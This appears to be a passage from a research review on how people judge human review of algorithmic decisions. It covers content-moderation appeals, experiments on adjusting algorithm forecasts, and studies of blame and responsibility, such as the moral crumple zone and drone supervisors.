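Each participant judged one decision from each of the four decision-makers. The researchers chose the post and the outcome at random, so a participant might see an expert panel remove a post he thought harmless. In every version, the decision-maker applied existing rules to an already published post and had no say over those rules. The experiment did not include an appeal, so it shows which humans people accept as judges of content, but only indirectly which they would accept as reviewers.

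Pan and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy as the outcome, meaning people's acceptance of an institution's authority. They based the measure on research about courts, which covers trustworthiness, neutrality, and support for the institution's existence and its power over the matter at hand. Perceived legitimacy therefore only partly overlaps with perceived fairness.

Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than the algorithm or the juries. Pan and colleagues had expected the juries to do well too, since jurors have only loose ties to the company and represent its users. The advantage reported for experts also did not extend to the contractors. Knowing that reviewers are human is evidently not enough to predict whether people will accept their decisions. Later research found that people saw lay juries as more legitimate when they were larger, politically balanced or representative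 of the nation, when their members had relevant knowledge, and when they could discuss the case. The best of these juries were seen as about as legitimate as experts.

Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The study focused on posts about which people disagree strongly, where the outcome is likely to matter a lot, so the difference might be smaller for disputes about spam. The finding is still discouraging for appeals. Everyone who appeals has already received a decision they dislike, and if the reviewer upholds it, the fact that the reviewer is human or an expert must make up for a second disappointment.

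In their comments, participants described algorithms as impartial but said their acceptance of algorithmic decisions depended on conditions such as human oversight. They also preferred decisions by groups to decisions by individuals. A company may therefore gain little by replacing an algorithmic reviewer with one hurried contractor. Pan and colleagues note that contractors have extremely little time for each post and follow detailed guidelines, which leaves them less room for judgement than one might expect of a human reviewer.

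### Coming after the decision

An officer who hears an appeal differs from one who takes part in the original decision, even if both read the same file. The appeal officer reviews a case that someone has already decided, and the applicant knows this.

A reviewer who took no part in the original decision can seem more independent. Pan and colleagues cite research in which litigants consistently preferred to have an impartial third party control the decision. Under *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, Ranking Digital Rights judges technology companies on what they disclose about appeals, including whether at least one human "not involved in the original content-moderation action" reviews each one and what part automation plays in the review. Without such separation, people may see an appeal as a continuation of the original decision. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic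 justice in Instagram and TikTok*, based on interviews with users who had lost their accounts, describes the result as an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". But independence is probably not enough, because the juries in Pan and colleagues' experiment were independent by design and still trailed the experts.

The law distinguishes degrees of reviewer independence that vignettes usually leave out. Lyons and colleagues describe how Australians can contest a government decision. The agency normally reviews its own decision first, and an outside tribunal may then review it again. Both can reconsider the facts and make a new decision. A court can consider only whether the process was lawful, and if it was not, the court can order the original decision-maker to decide again. In the bank example, a reviewer with only a court's powers might agree that the algorithm had used the wrong income figure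 and send the corrected file back to the same algorithm, which could still refuse the applicant even though she had won her appeal.

Anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or judgement to pull later judgements towards it, makes a reviewer less likely to correct a wrong decision. Suppose a bank's algorithm has wrongly refused 100 people and all of them appeal. Running the same algorithm on the same data would correct none of the refusals. An officer who judges every file afresh, and is right 80% of the time, would correct 80. If he adopted the algorithm's answer unchecked in half the cases, he would correct 40. The bank can hide the algorithm's score from him but not its answer, because he knows that people appeal against refusals.

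An appeal gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the first result. The applicant may point to a particular mistake, whereas an officer who supervises hundreds of automated decisions has to find the mistakes himself. The applicant also knows that her own case is under review, which readers of Kim's story could not tell. For both reasons, people might give a later reviewer more credit than a supervisor, but the experiments have not compared the two with the same powers and workload.

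Human involvement in the original decision can also make an appeal harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. An applicant needs to know how the machine reached its result and, if an officer decided on the machine's recommendation, how the officer assessed that recommendation. Advisory arrangements may therefore make decisions harder to challenge, even though they earned good fairness ratings in the German and Amsterdam experiments.

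The most obvious drawback of human review is delay. Suppose a loan officer reverses 20% of refusals but takes a month, while an algorithm reverses 10% and answers within the hour. If waiting a month halves what the loan is worth to the applicant, perhaps because another buyer may take the house, the two reviews are worth the same to her. If the wait is any longer, she should choose the algorithm, even if she would trust the officer more. Many people have learned to expect worse than a month's wait. In a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, which Lyons and colleagues describe, 230 had appealed against a moderation decision, and some complained that they had never received a reply or had been unable to reach a human. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they did not expect an answer.

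## Experiments with money or real choices at stake

Participants who rate an imaginary loan refusal and job seekers who choose between imaginary hiring systems lose nothing by answering carelessly. In a smaller group of experiments, participants earned money based on the decision or received goods to keep. They liked being able to change an algorithm's output, but when they had to choose between an algorithm and another person, most chose the algorithm.

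### A small power to adjust

The best-known finding, from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), concerns people who use algorithms. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model given the same facts. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory could earn up to $5 for accuracy. In the second, 816 online workers could earn up to 50 cents.

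| What participants could do with the model's predictions | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

Participants wanted some control over the model's predictions but seemed to care little how much. Among those who chose the model, participants who could move its predictions by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average, and those who could move them by up to 2 moved them by only 1.33.

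In a third study, researchers assigned each of 818 online workers a method for making ten predictions. Those who could adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept them, and they were about as satisfied when they could change a prediction by at most 10 percentiles as when there was no limit. The workers could then choose their method for the next ten predictions. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept its predictions. However, the second group had not made any predictions of their own, so they had not seen how badly they would do.

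The effect also occurs with human predictions. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust predictions by 5 percentiles raised the share who relied on the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who relied on another person's predictions from 21% to 41%. People may simply dislike committing to a forecast that isn't their own.

### More accepted and less accurate

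Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task in Zurich, but their 292 participants, mostly students, chose between the statistical model and an earlier human participant's predictions, instead of between the model and their own unaided predictions. They knew that the model's and the earlier participant's predictions were both off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected human predictions that differed from the model's by at most 2 percentiles.

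The task covered 20 students, and each participant chose a source before every block of five. One randomly drawn prediction determined the bonus. It paid 15 Swiss francs if it was within 5 percentiles of the true value, 3 francs less for every further 5 percentiles, and nothing beyond 25. Participants earned an average bonus of 6.10 francs, plus 5 francs for taking part.

For 108 of the participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could submit it or replace it with any number. The first group chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the second group chose it 7 percentage points more often. This difference is much smaller than in the American studies, perhaps because participants were giving up another person's judgement rather than their own. Those who could adjust the recommendation were also more confident in the predictions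 they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41).

Their predictions were nevertheless slightly worse, with an average error about 3% higher (18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without, p = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, although leaving them alone would have taken no effort, so token review was not the cause.

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were less likely to change the recommendations that most needed it. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64% of the rest. When they did adjust, they moved the least accurate recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

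A simplified example shows how such adjustments do harm. Suppose that the recommendations for four students are off by 2, 8, 20 and 40 percentiles, an average of 17.5, and that the person checking them moves each by 10 in a random direction. The recommendation that was off by 20 is now off by either 10 or 30, which is still 20 on average, and the one that was off by 40 likewise stays at 40 on average. But the one that was off by 2 is now off by 8 or 12, and the one that was off by 8 is now off by 2 or 18, so both are off by 10 on average. The overall average rises to 20 because random adjustments add error, on average, to predictions that were off by less than the size of the adjustment.

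The checker can make up for this if she knows which way the large errors go. If she moves the last two recommendations in the right direction, their errors fall to 10 and 30, and the average falls to 15 even though she still guesses on the first two. The Zurich participants had little chance of doing this because they had the same nine facts as the model. On paper, a student who does far worse than her profile suggests looks like any other strong student. Participants also received no feedback to learn from. But a loan officer who phones the applicant may find out something that wasn't in the algorithm's data, and Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments sometimes improve forecasts in such cases.

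Adjustment often made the model's predictions worse in the American studies too, yet overall accuracy improved in the first two. Many people who could not adjust the model had rejected it and relied on their own, worse predictions. Whether the power to adjust helps therefore depends on what people would otherwise do. Let *m* be the average error of the unchanged model, *a* its error after people adjust it, and *h* the error of people who predict alone. If the share who use the model rises from *u*₀ to *u*₁, and those who switch are typical, overall accuracy improves when

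(*u*₁ − *u*₀) × (*h* − *a*) > *u*₀ × (*a* − *m*)

The left side is the gain from people who switch to the model, and the right side is the loss from people who would have used it unchanged. With errors of 18, 19 and 24 percentiles for *m*, *a* and *h*, and use rising from 47% to 71%, the gain is 1.2 percentiles and the loss is 0.47. In Zurich there was no such gain because the two sources were designed to be equally accurate.

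A bank is closer to the Zurich case because it can run its algorithm on every application whether or not applicants approve, so their approval does not make its decisions more accurate. If its officers adjust as the Zurich participants did, the bank gives up some accuracy in return for whatever goodwill they earn. Sele and Chugunova therefore argue against putting a person into every automated decision by default, and say the right balance depends on how reliable the algorithm and the person checking it are.

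### When somebody else has the control

In both sets of experiments, the person who could adjust the prediction also earned the bonus, whereas under human review the officer has the control and the applicant bears the result. If people accept an algorithm because they like having control themselves, an officer's control should do little to make applicants accept it. If they mainly want somebody to be able to stop an obvious mistake, giving the officer control might work almost as well as giving it to the applicant.

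The evidence leans towards the first possibility, though no experiment here compares the two directly. Forecasters were nearly as happy to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged procedures controlled by an official, and rated them clearly fairer when the official did more. Forecasters also know how they will use their power, whereas applicants have to trust an officer they have probably never met. When Newman and colleagues gave a human resources team the power to adjust an algorithm's bonuses by 10%, the results did not establish that this made the process seem fairer than the algorithm alone.

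In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the people affected by an algorithm's decision could change it themselves. In 23 groups of two to seven, 71 participants divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they took home. Each participant entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm from Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly, proposed who should get what. Participants rated the fairness of the result three times: after seeing it, after an explanation of how the algorithm reached it, and after a chance to change it, first individually on screen and then as a group.

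Only 22% of the groups changed the allocation, but all of them considered it fair once they had had the chance to change it. The explanation had worked less consistently, reassuring some participants that the other members of their group had received what they wanted but showing others that the shares were unequal. Trying out changes led 17 participants to realise that the algorithm's allocation might be the best available. One said that trying to change it "makes you even more solid about admitting the result".

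The design cannot separate the effect of being able to change the result from the effect of discussing it. The chance to change the result always came last and included a discussion, and no group had the discussion without that chance. In interviews, 26 participants valued the human acknowledgement in the discussion, and 45 said it helped them understand what the others wanted. One man said the division began to feel fairer "because there's people behind the words". The algorithm's numbers also limited participants' control in practice. In one group, one participant wanted to give away an item and another wanted to take it, but the group left the allocation unchanged after a third said this would greatly lower the giver's score.

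These groups were also dividing goods among equals, and no authority could refuse them anything. A bank could give a loan applicant some similar control, without involving an officer, by letting her try different sums and repayment periods and see how the algorithm's decision changed. She would still not have the conversation that many of the participants valued.

### Choosing the algorithm, then preferring the human's decisions

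*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports a redistribution experiment in which other people or an algorithm decided how much participants earned, which is closer to the position of somebody under review. The 212 participants, almost all students, came from the University of Hamburg's participant pool. Most of them earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them, showed both partners what each had earned, and asked whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them. This happened six times with different partners, and one result, drawn at random, determined the pay, which averaged €8.72.

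The human decision-maker was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm used the answers of 506 people surveyed about fair divisions. If both partners wanted the same decision-maker, they got it, and if they disagreed, the decision-maker was chosen at random.

Participants chose the algorithm in about 64% of cases. Fear of favouritism does not seem to explain this. Some participants knew that the human would see which of two paintings each partner preferred, which can lead people to favour those who share their taste. They chose the algorithm just as often as participants whose preferences stayed secret, though this knowledge lowered their later fairness ratings by about a third of a point out of seven. Participants who had earned more through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they expected a person to appreciate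 what they had done.

When participants later saw the results, they were more satisfied with the human's decisions than with the algorithm's. The result for fairness depends on the analysis. Chugunova and Luhan described the decisions as "equally fair" in their 2022 working paper, but concluded in the published article that people rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer. Both versions contain both results. Across all participants, including some who had no choice of decision-maker, the human's decisions were rated 0.12 points fairer (standard error 0.10). When each person's ratings of the human are compared with their own ratings of the algorithm, the difference is 0.24 points (standard error 0.12). A small advantage for the human is therefore likely but not certain.

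The algorithm was also rated less fair because its decisions were less consistent. It decided separately about each type of token, using the survey answers as probabilities, so it sometimes redistributed what people had earned by effort but not what they had gained by luck. About 13% of its decisions fitted no single principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the human ones. Such decisions scored 1.38 points lower on fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. This lowered the algorithm's average score by about 0.14 points, in addition to the human's advantage when the decisions were otherwise alike. Participants readily accepted principles they didn't share, as long as the decision-maker applied one consistently.

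Most participants in Hamburg and Zurich chose an algorithm over a person when their own money depended on it, which makes it hard to argue that people generally want a human to decide. However, the amounts were small and the participants were mostly students. The Hamburg participants were also choosing between a single stranger and an algorithm based on the pooled views of several hundred people. Chugunova and Luhan acknowledge that some may have worried about an arbitrary individual, although participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

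The results are easier to reconcile if people want a human in addition to the algorithm rather than in place of it. The job seekers who strongly preferred systems with a human were choosing between an AI alone and an AI together with a person, whereas the Hamburg participants had to choose one or the other. In Zurich, participants mostly chose the algorithm, and did so even more when they could correct it. They gave an average of 75 when asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). However, they had no money at stake in that answer, and neither experiment offered an algorithm with a reviewer to people whose money somebody else controlled.

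Preferences about who decides can also affect how people behave. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bai and colleagues in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers who got their lists from the computer thought the assignment was fairer and collected items almost 20% more efficiently.

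## Experiments on blame and responsibility when a human reviews

Participants in most of the experiments so far judged a decision without knowing whether it was a mistake. When a mistake comes to light, people also want to know who is to blame, and the reviewer is one more person they can blame. Suppose the bank's algorithm refuses the woman's loan because it has mixed up her record with somebody else's, an officer approves the refusal, and a newspaper reports it. People could blame the bank for buying the algorithm, the software company for building it, or the officer for letting the mistake through.

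Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that the officer will get too much of the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the companies behind it. A fatal Tesla crash in May 2016 looks like an example. Neither the car's Autopilot system nor its driver noticed a lorry crossing the road ahead, so neither braked. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) recount in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* that the press mostly blamed the driver. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

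Other scholars expect the algorithm to protect the officer from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote the legal scholar Surden's example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score, after which the defendant commits a crime. Critics can point to the score the judge ignored, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it in his defence. If the algorithm does protect them, officials have a good reason to approve whatever it recommends. Albright found that a lenient recommendation made Kentucky judges about 50% more likely to set lenient bail in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation.

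Both predictions can be true because they concern different situations. Elish's is about how adding a human operator affects the blame on a machine's owner, which should worry a bank that adds an officer to an automated process. A court that gives its judges a risk score should worry about Surden's prediction, which concerns how a machine affects the blame on a human decision-maker.

Studies of responsibility also measure three different things. Researchers can ask observers how much blame each party deserves, ask the person harmed whom she holds responsible, or ask the reviewer how responsible he feels. These answers can differ, because an officer who had no power to change a refusal may feel no responsibility for it even though people who read about the case blame him. Most of the evidence comes from observers.

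### A human who monitors a machine

Awad and his co-authors asked American online workers about a car that had killed a pedestrian. A human or a machine drove the car, and in most versions a second driver monitored the first and had to step in if something went wrong. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

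When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. The cases closer to human review are those in which both made a mistake, with the main driver failing to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failing to correct the error. The averages below are from the second experiment, which had 779 participants, as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) first reported it.

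| Who drives | Who monitors | Blame on the person in the car | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nobody | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| Machine | Human | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Human | Nobody | 75.7 | 36.3 |

Making the passenger a monitor raised blame on the person by 37.6 points and lowered blame on the car or its maker by 16.1 points. Elish would expect that drop, but the person gained more blame than the car or its maker lost, so the two ratings together rose from about 108 to 130. Much of the increase presumably reflects the monitor's own mistake, since a passenger in a fully automated car has no task to fail at.

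The first experiment, with 786 participants, removes this difference. In two of its cars a machine drove, monitored by a second machine in one and by a human in the other. Both monitors made the same mistake, but the driving machine got 57.2 points of blame when its monitor was human, compared with 68 points for machines in the all-machine car. This is the best evidence for a crumple zone in these experiments, because the only thing that changed was whether the monitor was a person. Participants thought humans and machines equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not seem to explain the result.

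The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When both drivers made mistakes, the human got about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two experiments. In later experiments, Awad and colleagues found a gap of 10.7 points among 375 participants and only 2.6 points among 2,000. The gap was also small, at 3.6 points, in dilemmas where the car had to kill either one pedestrian or five, which made it less clear what counted as a mistake. In the 2018 version, the researchers reported no difference for these dilemmas.

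The human monitor also differed somewhat from the operator Elish describes. Participants read that his job was to step in and that swerving would have saved the pedestrian, but not that he had half a second to react or had sat through hours of uneventful driving, so blaming him was fairly reasonable. To find out whether people also blame a monitor who could have done very little, researchers would have to vary how much time and information he had.

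### An official who follows an algorithm

Ozer and his co-authors tested whether people blame an official less for a bad decision when an algorithm advised on it. Two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, read about a judge who gave probation to a defendant in a repeat drunk-driving case. The defendant then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either followed or overruled it. Respondents then said how much they blamed those involved.

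Respondents blamed judges who had followed the algorithm slightly more than judges who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Judges who had overruled it got about 6% more blame. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no significant difference to how much they blamed the judge.

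In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the differences went in the same direction but were smaller and no longer significant, so the extra blame on judges who take advice may not be real. The evidence that following advice doesn't protect judges from blame is stronger, because none of the three samples suggested that it does. Ozer and colleagues estimate a chance of about 1% that following the algorithm really lowers blame and that their second experiment would still have shown a significant increase. However, they studied only one kind of mistake. People might react differently if a judge followed an algorithm's advice and gave a discriminatory sentence, since they might then ask whether the prejudice was the judge's own.

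The second experiment also offers a possible reason why following the algorithm did not shield the judge from blame. Respondents who read that he had followed it were more likely to say that he should have relied more on his own judgement, and people who said this blamed him more. One respondent wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm on blame, but the percentage means little because the effect itself is too small to distinguish from zero. Respondents also answered after reading about the death, which made it easy to say that the judge should have thought harder.

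Respondents' trust in experts mattered more when the judge overruled the algorithm. In that case, the most trusting respondents blamed him about 33% more than the least trusting did. Surden's warning may therefore apply to officials whose public trusts experts, but on average respondents did not blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm than for following it.

Officials could still use an algorithm to avoid blame if they wrongly believed that it protected them. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, looked for this behavior in personnel decisions. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine that they were managers predicting how well software engineers would do as consultants. Some read that the company would promote the engineers with the best predictions, and others read that it would dismiss those with the worst. Participants could make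 the predictions themselves or delegate the task to an algorithm. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, participants would be expected to delegate more often when the predictions led to dismissals than when they led to promotions.

Participants delegated dismissals only slightly more often than promotions (about 25% versus 21%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Seeing the algorithm make predictions beforehand made a larger difference, reducing delegation from 30% to 15%. The experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance because no employee or colleague was there to blame the participants. It also didn't collect ratings of blame, so it shows what decision-makers do with an algorithm, not how others judge them for it.

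### Blaming the algorithm itself

An algorithm could also draw blame away from the people and companies behind it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports on two groups of about 200 Americans each, who read about bail decisions based on the records of real defendants in Florida. In the first group's cases, either an AI program or an experienced judge advised a junior judge, who always followed the advice. In the second group's cases, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant assessed eight cases, four with the AI program and four with a human in its place.

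Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, whether as an adviser or a decision-maker, but did not blame either very much. They distinguished between the two more clearly when looking ahead, and saw humans as having more authority over the task, more of the skills it needed and a stronger obligation to protect defendants or prevent crimes. People therefore seem to expect less of an AI than of a human but blame it about as much when it gets something wrong.

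The results for advisers don't show whether the AI reduced the blame on the junior judge, because participants rated only the adviser. People who blame the adviser might blame the judge less, or they might blame the judge just as much. Ozer and colleagues asked about the judge and found that participants blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) covered more of the parties but left out the reviewer. In one experiment, 209 Americans read about a company whose AI system had turned down a software developer called Taylor. In another, 406 read about a hospital whose AI system had classed Taylor as a non-critical patient although she had the symptoms of a heart attack. After an eight-hour wait, she either got some medication or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer, and the company or hospital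 deserved.

When the AI explained that it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman, blame rose for the developer and the company but not for the AI. Taylor's death raised blame for the hospital most, with smaller increases for the developer and the AI. People therefore still blame organisations when an AI decides alone, and blame them more when the harm is worse or the reason more offensive. Participants who mentioned the people behind the system when explaining their answers tended to blame the AI less.

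The experiments differ so much in what they compare that it helps to set them side by side.

| Experiment | Harm | Human's role | Parties rated | Who gained or lost blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Car kills a pedestrian | Drives, monitors or just rides | Person in the car; car or its maker | When both erred, the monitor gained and the car or maker lost |
| Ozer and colleagues | Drunk driver on probation kills a pedestrian | Judge decides, with or without advice | Judge and advisers | Algorithm gained some; judge lost none |
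| Maasland and Weißmüller | Imagined dismissals | Manager predicts or delegates | Nobody | Not measured |
| Lima and colleagues, bail | Wrongful jailing or a new offence | Advises, or decides in place of the AI | Adviser or decision-maker | No clear difference between AI and human |
| Lima and colleagues, hiring and hospital | Job refused; patient dies | None | AI, developer, company or hospital | Sexist reason: developer and company gained. Death: hospital gained most |

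### Whether the organisation gets less blame

A bank deciding whether to add an officer most needs to know whether people would then blame the bank less. Only the car experiments come close to testing this, and they suggest that people might. But the 16-point fall in blame averages some participants' ratings of the car with others' ratings of the company that made it, and the researchers did not analyse the two separately. People might blame the machine much less when a human is monitoring it and still blame the company almost as much.

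The person in the car is also usually the maker's customer, while the loan officer is the bank's employee. The bank hired and trained him, and perhaps gave him four hundred refusals to approve in a morning. People who know this may treat his mistake as the bank's, so he might shield the bank from blame less than a driver shields a car maker. But people may still blame the operator instead of the employer. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the press concentrated on how distracted the back-up driver had been, even though the driver was working for Uber.

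The other experiments cannot settle the matter. Lima and colleagues did not test a reviewer in the hiring and hospital cases, and Ozer and colleagues did not test an algorithm that decided without a judge. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues ask how citizens hold public organisations responsible for discrimination by humans and by algorithms, but comparing the two does not show what a reviewer adds to an algorithm.

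A direct test could present the same wrongful refusal in three versions. In the first, the algorithm decides alone. In the second, an officer studies the file and misses the mistake. In the third, the officer approves the refusal without reading the file, along with hundreds of others. Participants would rate the blame due to the officer, the bank and the software company separately. If Elish is right, the bank should get less blame in the second and third versions than in the first. If people recognise token review and resent it, the bank should get at least as much blame in the third version as in the first.

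How participants assign blame would also matter. If they rate each party on a separate scale, they can blame the officer without blaming the bank less, as Ozer and colleagues' respondents did with the algorithm and the judge. If they had to divide 100 points of blame among the parties, every point given to the officer would leave one fewer for the others, and the results would show a crumple zone whether or not participants thought the bank less guilty.

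### Blame from the person harmed

Participants in these experiments assigned blame only as observers. None had suffered the harm described in the stories about pedestrians, defendants and patients, or even imagined suffering it. Chun and colleagues found that recipients and observers of a performance report rated respect similarly, but blame may work differently because the person harmed usually wants something from whoever she blames. The woman who was refused a loan needs somebody to correct the mistake, and the officer who signed the letter may be the only person she can reach, even if she thinks someone or something else is more at fault.

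The closest evidence is about delegation between people. Maasland and Weißmüller describe experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) and by Oexl and Grossman (2013), in which people affected by an unpleasant decision blamed the person who carried it out instead of the person responsible for making it. Oexl and Grossman's title, *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, also fits Elish's operator. If people harmed by an algorithm react the same way, they could blame an officer who merely signs its refusals instead of the managers who installed it. But those managers would have delegated to a machine as well as to a person, and the people affected may take that into account when assigning blame.

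Legal action is a stricter measure of blame than a rating because it takes time and money. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked whether people would use legal channels to hold algorithms accountable for unfair or incorrect decisions. To apply this question to human review, researchers would have to ask applicants whether they would sue the officer, the bank or the developer, and test whether the officer's involvement changed their choice.

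### How responsible the reviewer feels

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) put 274 participants in the reviewer's position. They supervised an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. In each one, the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

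An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or one. The AI was simulated and made no mistakes in the first nine videos, so the correct action was always available in those. In the last video, every action led to a crash, though some looked sensible. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale, and rated the responsibility of the system and its developer in the same way.

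Participants with a single action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest decline from six actions to two, but the drop from two to one was clearly larger. Participants with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it.

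None of the participants could have prevented the final crash, but those with two or more actions to choose from took more responsibility for it, apparently because their choice had looked real. Reviewers in a moral crumple zone might feel the same way. An organisation could give them only two bad options, and they might still accept responsibility for the result. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

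However, earlier crashes may explain part of the difference. Participants with one action could hardly go wrong in the first nine videos, while the others made mistakes and saw their drones crash. When they answered the question, some in the second group may have felt responsible for all their flights, not only the last one. Asking about a crash after a single video would avoid this.

Faas and colleagues report their findings on the AI's responsibility inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that judgements about the AI and its developer "did not change between conditions". In the results, they report a significant difference for the AI (p < 0.01), which a further test places between the group with one action and the group with six. Only the developer's responsibility showed no significant difference.

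The difference between groups in the AI's responsibility was statistically significant but small. Faas and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and calculates a statistic, *H*, that is larger when the groups' ranks differ more. With four groups, *H* averages 3 if the groups do not differ. *H* was 98.9 for participants' own responsibility and 11.4 for the AI's. Dividing *H* by one less than the number of participants gives a rough measure of effect size, 0.36 for the participants and 0.04 for the AI.

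This affects whether anyone else takes on the responsibility that a powerless reviewer no longer feels. According to the abstract, nobody does. The results are compatible with the AI taking on a little, but Faas and colleagues write only that judgements of the AI "varied more" with one action than with six, which does not establish that they were higher. On either reading, the developer took on none. The researchers did not ask about the organisation that ran the drone, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

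### Reviewers who can only approve

Participants whom the AI left with one action could only approve or reject it, much like a loan officer whose screen offers only the algorithm's recommendation. They rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, which is sensible because rejecting it did nothing to save the drone. But if an officer can reject a recommended refusal and the applicant then gets her loan, or somebody looks at her file again, he has two real options. The drone experiment suggests that he would feel about as responsible as if he had six.

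Participants in the drone experiment could see that the AI had taken their options away. Officers more often lose their choice in less visible ways. An officer who has two minutes per file, and must write a page of reasons each time he disagrees with the algorithm, is allowed to disagree but in practice can often only agree. He may not notice that his workload limits him, and may go on feeling responsible for decisions he hardly makes. Or he may come to feel that he only operates the machine. The experiment cannot show which is more likely.

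Participants with only one available action, and so no choice, made better decisions in the first nine videos than the other groups, but those with two actions did no better than those with six. The group that performed best also felt least responsible. This result depends on the fact that the AI never made a mistake. If a bank's algorithm wrongly refuses an applicant, an officer who can only approve the algorithm's decision cannot correct it, so the applicant gets neither a second judgement nor a person who feels responsible for the refusal.

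Observers may blame reviewers more than reviewers blame themselves. Some of Ozer and colleagues' respondents blamed a person simply for holding the office, and observers will not usually know what options the reviewer had. A reviewer who can only approve might therefore feel little responsibility and still get most of the blame. None of these experiments collected both reviewers' and observers' views of the same mistake, so they do not show how often those views differ.

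### Accountability and perceived fairness

If people think a decision is fairer because somebody has to answer for it, then blame partly explains why human review makes decisions seem fairer. But people might also welcome having someone to blame without thinking the procedure is any fairer. After a mistake, the officer would then take some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the bank, and the woman would have no more confidence in the bank's decisions than before.

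The experiments on reviewers cannot distinguish between these possibilities because none measured both the perceived fairness of the procedure and who was blamed for a mistake. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Kern and colleagues, and Yurrita and colleagues varied the human's role and asked about fairness. Awad and colleagues and Ozer and colleagues varied who or what took part in the decision and asked about blame. In the Amsterdam rentals experiment, perceived fairness was associated with perceived ability and integrity, and people can consider an official able and principled without expecting him to face consequences for his mistakes.

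In the hiring and hospital experiments, Lima and colleagues measured both fairness and blame in the same people. The sexist explanation made the rejection seem much less fair and increased the blame on the developer and the company. This shows that people look for somebody to blame when a decision seems unfair, but not that having somebody to blame makes a decision seem fairer. No human reviewed the AI's decisions in these experiments.

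Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment on suspended accounts also measured accountability and fairness. No form of appeal changed either one, so the experiment cannot show what happens to fairness when accountability rises.

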